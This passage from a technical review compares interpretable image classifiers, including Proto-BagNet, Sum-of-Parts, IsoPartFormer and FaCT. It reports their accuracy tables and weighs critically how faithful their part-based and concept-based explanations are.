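Here $e^c_{ji}$ is the dependency weight for class $c$, $\text{edge}^{ji}_k$ contains the position information, and the brackets join the two into one vector. Ge and colleagues trained this network to match the original classifier's class probabilities. They then used its gradients to calculate how much each concept and each connection counted for or against a class.

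When GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph "school bus", all four concepts and the relations between them counted in favour of that class. When Xception mistook a fire engine for an ambulance, the explanation showed that the wheels counted against "fire engine" and in favour of "ambulance". This is more helpful for finding the cause of a mistake than a heat map over the whole vehicle.

However, the relation scores describe the second network, which may not work the same way as the classifier. It receives the positions of the concepts explicitly, so it could learn to use them even if the classifier ignores layout. In most photographs of fire engines the parts are in their usual places, so a network could reproduce the classifier's outputs with or without using the positions. Ge and colleagues masked concepts at random during training, which tests whether the two networks react similarly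 to missing parts, but not whether they react similarly to parts in the wrong place. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to complicated surrogates also applies here, because the second network has many weights of its own.

A BagNet would be a useful control, because the distance between two far-apart parts can't affect its logits. If the method gave large scores to such relations in a BagNet, the scores would have to come from the second network. For other classifiers, an experimenter could move the ladder in an image of a fire engine and check whether the output changes as the relation scores predict.

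Listing the interactions between parts also makes an explanation longer and harder to read. Five parts have 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more parts, while twenty parts have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Such a list is practical only if most of the interactions are negligible or if the explanation stops at pairs. An explanation that stops at pairs would miss the three-way dependence in a network that recognises a bicycle only when the wheels, frame and handlebar are all in place.

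## Classifiers built so that explanations by parts are exact

If a wheel's effect on the classifier's output depends on the frame, no method can give the wheel a single correct score. Some researchers have therefore changed the classifier instead of the explanation. One way is to keep the evidence for each part separate, so that a part's score depends only on that part's pixels. The other is to let the network use the whole image but design its layers so that each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly. Either change can make the classifier less accurate.

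### Prototypes limited to small patches

ProtoPNet's prototypes can respond to pixels far outside the box shown in the explanation because their receptive fields are so large. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) solves this by putting prototypes on top of a BagNet. The resulting Proto-BagNet compares each prototype only with patches 33 pixels wide, whereas a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50 has receptive fields 427 pixels wide.

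They tested it on a medical task, the detection of drusen, which are fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. The network has five prototypes for drusen and five for healthy tissue. If $d_{jp}$ is the squared distance between the features of prototype $j$ and those of patch $p$, the prototype's score is the average similarity of the five best-matching patches:

$$s_j=\frac15\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top 5}}\log\frac{d_{jp}+1}{d_{jp}+\epsilon}$$

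The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each prototype counts only towards its own class.

The training and validation data contained 34,962 scans, and the test set had 248 scans with drusen and 250 without. The last column gives the published detection rates converted to numbers of scans.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Scans with drusen missed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 1 |
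| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 2 |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 6 |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 15 |

Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable, but missing 15 scans instead of one or two could matter in a clinic. The small patches explain only part of this increase, since the BagNet without prototypes missed six. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some design choices and training penalties reduce accuracy while making the prototypes easier to interpret.

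The explanations were good. An ophthalmologist could describe all five drusen prototypes without surrounding context, and in 40 scans she annotated, 84% of the highlighted patches contained drusen. When the researchers masked everything except the highlighted patches, the network separated the two classes as well as before. This result is almost guaranteed, because the score depends only on the best-matching patches, which the masking left intact.

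Drusen suit this design because they are small enough to fit into a patch. Djoumessi and colleagues also describe the task as solved in terms of accuracy and point out that other tasks may need larger patches. If a bicycle fills the photograph, for example, its wheel would not fit into a patch 33 pixels wide.

### Larger receptive fields

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) tried receptive fields of many sizes. They took features from different depths of standard networks, added prototypes, and calculated exactly which pixels could affect each match. Their test set, CUB, contains photographs of 200 bird species.

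| Network supplying the features | Average receptive field, as a share of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 10% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 15% | 57.2% |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 16% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13, later layer | 34% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, later layer | 53% | 79.8% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points when the receptive field grew from a tenth of the image to all of it. But ResNet-18 and VGG-16 differed in accuracy by 19 points, although their receptive fields were almost the same size. Later layers also come after more processing than earlier ones, so even comparing layers within VGG-13 or VGG-16 does not isolate the effect of the receptive field.

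### Why separate parts may not be enough

If a task depends on interactions, a classifier that adds up single parts must make errors. Take the earlier bicycle, with a logit of 2 for the wheels alone, 1 for the frame alone and 6 for both. Suppose an additive explanation gives the wheels $a$ points and the frame $b$. Its total error over the three incomplete or complete bicycles is

$$|2-a|+|1-b|+|6-a-b|\ \ge\ |6-2-1|=3$$

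No choice of $a$ and $b$ reduces the error below 3, the size of the interaction. Adding the interaction as a third term removes the error.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves more general versions of both results. For the functions it studies, the smallest possible error of a model that adds up single features grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. Using groups of features that match the interactions brings the error to zero.

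The Sum-of-Parts classifier learns which groups of image patches to use. For each image, it selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the patches. A pretrained vision transformer classifies each group separately, with the other patches masked, and the final logit is a weighted sum of the results. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with marked object regions, Sum-of-Parts misclassified 26.7% of images, compared with 50.1% for BagNet and 9.7% for the same transformer given the whole image.

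The shapes of the groups could reveal the class, because the network that selects them has access to the whole image. It might, for example, select one pattern of patches for bicycles and another for cars. You and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the class from the group shapes alone, and its accuracy was no better than chance. This is good evidence that the shapes don't encode the class in a simple way. However, each group's weight still depends on all the groups, so a group's contribution can change when another part of the image changes.

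### Isolated parts and pairs

The transformer of Tomczyk and colleagues, IsoPartFormer, uses the same named regions for every image and gives interactions their own terms. It works in five steps:

1. A pretrained transformer, DINOv2, supplies features for every patch. An algorithm uses them to separate the object from the background and to divide it into six parts, such as a bird's head and wing. It learns finer sub-parts at the same time, which help it to place the parts consistently. Nobody has to label any parts.
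2. The patches of each part go through a vision transformer alone. The software removes all other patch tokens from the input, so self-attention cannot bring in information from them. It also shifts the position codes so that each part lies at the centre of the grid.
3. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, the last few layers process the two sets of tokens together. This result affects only the pair's own term and leaves the terms of the two parts unchanged.
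4. The network compares each part and each pair with a learned prototype for every class.
5. The sum of the results is the logit.

If $f_k$ describes part $k$, $P_{ck}$ is its prototype for class $c$, and $w_k$ is the share of the object's area that the part covers, the part's term is

$$z_c^{(k)}=s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)$$

where $s$ is a learned scale. The terms for pairs have the same form, but all pairs have equal weight. A perfect match gives 0 and anything less gives a negative number, so every term is really a penalty. The explanation therefore compares the predicted class with the next three. With invented numbers, let $s$ be 20 and let the wheels cover 30% of the bicycle. If their similarity is 0.9 to the "bicycle" prototype and 0.6 to each of the three alternatives, the terms are −0.6 and −2.4, and the wheels contribute 1.8 points to the lead of "bicycle".

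Two design choices limit what "isolated" means here. The algorithm that divides the object into parts uses features of the whole image, so a change to the frame could move the boundary of a wheel. The position codes are also centred separately for each part, so the input for a pair of parts does not directly encode the distance or direction between them. The pair terms can represent that a wheel and a frame occur together, but apparently not that the wheel is below the frame.

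### Removing and exchanging parts

An exact sum alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since even an ordinary ResNet's logit is a sum of terms for separate positions. Tomczyk and colleagues make the same point about any classifier with a linear final layer, so they tested whether the terms predict what happens when the image changes.

They removed parts from 200 bird photographs and compared each removal's effect on the output with the part's claimed contribution. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other part-based classifiers. Sum-of-Parts, whose logit is also an exact sum, had a correlation of 0.04. One likely reason is that it can select and weight its groups differently once part of the image is missing.

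They also measured how much the evidence for a part changed when they removed all the other parts. The change was zero for IsoPartFormer and between 8% and 52% for the prototype-based and part-based transformers. When they allowed full attention in IsoPartFormer, the change rose to about 20%, so the zero change was due to the isolation, not the choice of parts. Learning better regions would not be enough to remove this dependence. For example, PCMNet, by Alehdaghi and colleagues, learns its regions but still takes their features from an ordinary ResNet-50.

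The swap test is the most convincing because it replaces a part with real content instead of a blank area. Tomczyk and colleagues exchanged a part for the same part from an image of another class, such as one bird's head for another's. On the seven datasets with closely related classes (two of birds, and one each of aircraft, cars, flowers, dogs, and cats and dogs), the new part's term favoured the old class in at most 0.5% of cases and the donor's class in 57 to 80%. In the remaining cases it favoured a third class, which is unsurprising when many species have similar wings or tails. The other parts' terms each changed by at most 0.044. Even with isolation, these terms can change slightly because $w_k$ depends on the area of the whole object.

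A user can therefore change one part and expect the other parts' terms to stay almost the same. The published swap results do not cover the four datasets of more varied objects or the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

In a pilot study with 33 people, those who saw IsoPartFormer's explanations correctly predicted its decision 51.5% of the time. The figure was 46.5% for ProtoViT, another prototype-based transformer, and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer, which also learns parts. The study reports a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer, so it is weak evidence that isolation makes explanations more useful to people.

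### What isolation costs

Tomczyk and colleagues measured the accuracy of several classifiers on CUB before and after isolating the regions in their explanations. They then retrained the last layers so that each network could adapt.

| Classifier | Original | Isolated, same weights | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
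| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% (with full attention) | – | 91.9% |

The results for PDiscoFormer show why it matters whether a network is retrained after its regions are isolated from one another. It lost 33 points at first, but retraining recovered all except 3.7 of them. The original network depended heavily on exchanges between regions, but it could learn to do nearly as well without them. Some of the initial loss may also have come from inputs with far fewer tokens than usual.

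Isolation lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model with full attention. It averaged 94.3% over eleven datasets, compared with 93.7% for the best classifier without isolation, but this version used a much larger transformer. With a transformer the same size as that classifier's, it averaged 93.0%.

The large version also did worse than the best classifier without isolation on cars and on three of the four datasets of varied objects. IsoPartFormer receives only the object, while the other classifiers can also use the background, such as the water around a ship. Some of the difference may therefore come from the missing background rather than from isolating parts.

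### Tracing concepts through the whole image

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not isolate anything. Their classifier, FaCT, processes the whole image, but its layers allow an exact calculation of where each logit came from. It is built from B-cos layers, in which a unit with weights $w$ of length 1 turns the input $x$ into

$$y=|\cos(w,x)|^{B-1}\;w^{\top}x$$

The exponent $B$ controls how strongly the layer favours inputs that point in the same direction as $w$. For any one image the cosine is a number, so the layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. A stack of such layers also reduces to one matrix for that image. The layers add no constants, so this matrix accounts for the whole output.

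FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers. The autoencoder represents the features at each position with a few active concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network receives only the features rebuilt from these concepts, so the concepts are part of the computation, whereas CRAFT extracts its concepts afterwards. The same arithmetic divides a logit among the concepts and a concept's activation among the pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit.

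Parchami-Araghi and colleagues dropped three assumptions that earlier methods often make:

- Concepts need not belong to one class. FaCT has a concept for animal eyes that many species share. When it mistook basketball for volleyball, the explanation showed that concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs had supported both classes.
- Concepts need not be small. Some cover a wooden surface or a shoreline.
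- Concepts need not match parts that people have labelled, or have a name at all.

Without labelled parts, it is harder to check whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. Their C²-score uses DINOv2 to do this. For concept $k$ and image $I$, it averages DINOv2's features over the pixels, weighted by how much each pixel contributed to the concept, to get a vector $E_k(I)$. The concept's consistency is

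$$\sum_{I\neq J}S_{k,I}\,S_{k,J}\cos\big(E_k(I),E_k(J)\big)$$

where $S_{k,I}$ is the share of the concept's total activation that occurs in image $I$. The C²-score is the average over all concepts minus the score of a concept with random pixel maps. The subtraction matters because images of a single class resemble one another anyway. Random maps score about 0.40 within a class and almost zero across all of ImageNet.

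FaCT scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network it was built from. In a user study, the score was positively correlated with the interpretability ratings of all 38 participants, which gives it some support. But it depends on what DINOv2 represents as similar, and a consistent concept can still be hard to name.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels. Participants who could see which pixels had activated a concept rated early-layer concepts about half a point higher. The published comparison covers only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without the pixel maps. Some of those low averages were probably due to chance, so a second group's ratings would tend to be higher even if the maps were useless. Ratings are also weaker evidence than a test of whether people can predict the classifier's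 decisions.

On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks. This figure doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers in the first place. In the comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, a B-cos transformer averaged 83.2% over the eleven datasets, well below the best part-based classifiers, although it started from different pretrained weights.

An exact trace can still be unhelpful, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that a faithful explanation may not be interpretable. In an early layer, a few concepts were active in every image, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. These concepts contribute to the logit for "bicycle", but also to every other decision.

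### Forbidding interaction or tracing it

IsoPartFormer and FaCT both compute a class score as an exact sum of contributions, but they differ in how those contributions respond to changes elsewhere in the image. If IsoPartFormer gives a bird's head 1.8 points, a user can expect the head to contribute about the same amount after the tail is replaced. In FaCT, replacing the tail could also change the head's contribution, because the model's weights vary with the image.

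FaCT is more flexible. It can represent textures, backgrounds and scenes, and it works on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. IsoPartFormer needs objects that it can divide into comparable parts, which is easier for 200 species of bird than for ImageNet's classes, which include bicycles and volcanoes. Isolation is better for finding out what would happen if a part changed, while tracing is better for finding out what a classifier used in a particular photograph, especially if it may not have been a part.

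Either kind of explanation applies only to the classifier that produced it. IsoPartFormer may recognise a bird from its head while an ordinary transformer recognises the same bird from the branch it sits on, even if both give the right label. This isn't a problem for a hospital that can use the purpose-built classifier instead, but that classifier's explanations don't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

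Starting from an existing network does not remove this limitation. Sum-of-Parts leaves its pretrained transformer unchanged but gives it masked images, and its error rate on ImageNet-S is 17 points higher than the transformer's. FaCT stays closer to the B-cos network it starts from, keeping that network's weights and most of its accuracy. Its concepts may therefore help explain that B-cos network, but not a standard ResNet trained separately.

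### Accuracy gaps and the value of configuration

The accuracy lost through isolation reflects the loss of information about both the content of the other parts and their arrangement, so it does not show how much configuration alone matters. This is true even of the closest comparison, between IsoPartFormer with and without full attention, where the architecture and the parts are the same. Adding the pair terms raised accuracy on CUB from 89.2% to 90.0%, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of the photographs in which single parts were most ambiguous. If those terms contain no direct information about relative position, the improvement probably comes mainly from combinations of content. An experimenter could test the value of configuration by giving the pair terms the distance and direction between the parts and measuring any further gain.

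A small gap in performance also doesn't show that ordinary networks ignore configuration. PDiscoFormer could do almost as well without exchanges between regions, even though the original network depended on them.

The choice of classes matters too. All birds have their heads, wings and tails in roughly the same arrangement, so configuration can do little to distinguish one species of sparrow from another. But a classifier that couldn't use arrangement would fail completely on the anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are probably much closer to the birds in this respect, judging by how little accuracy the transformer of Qin and colleagues lost when trained only on shuffled photographs.
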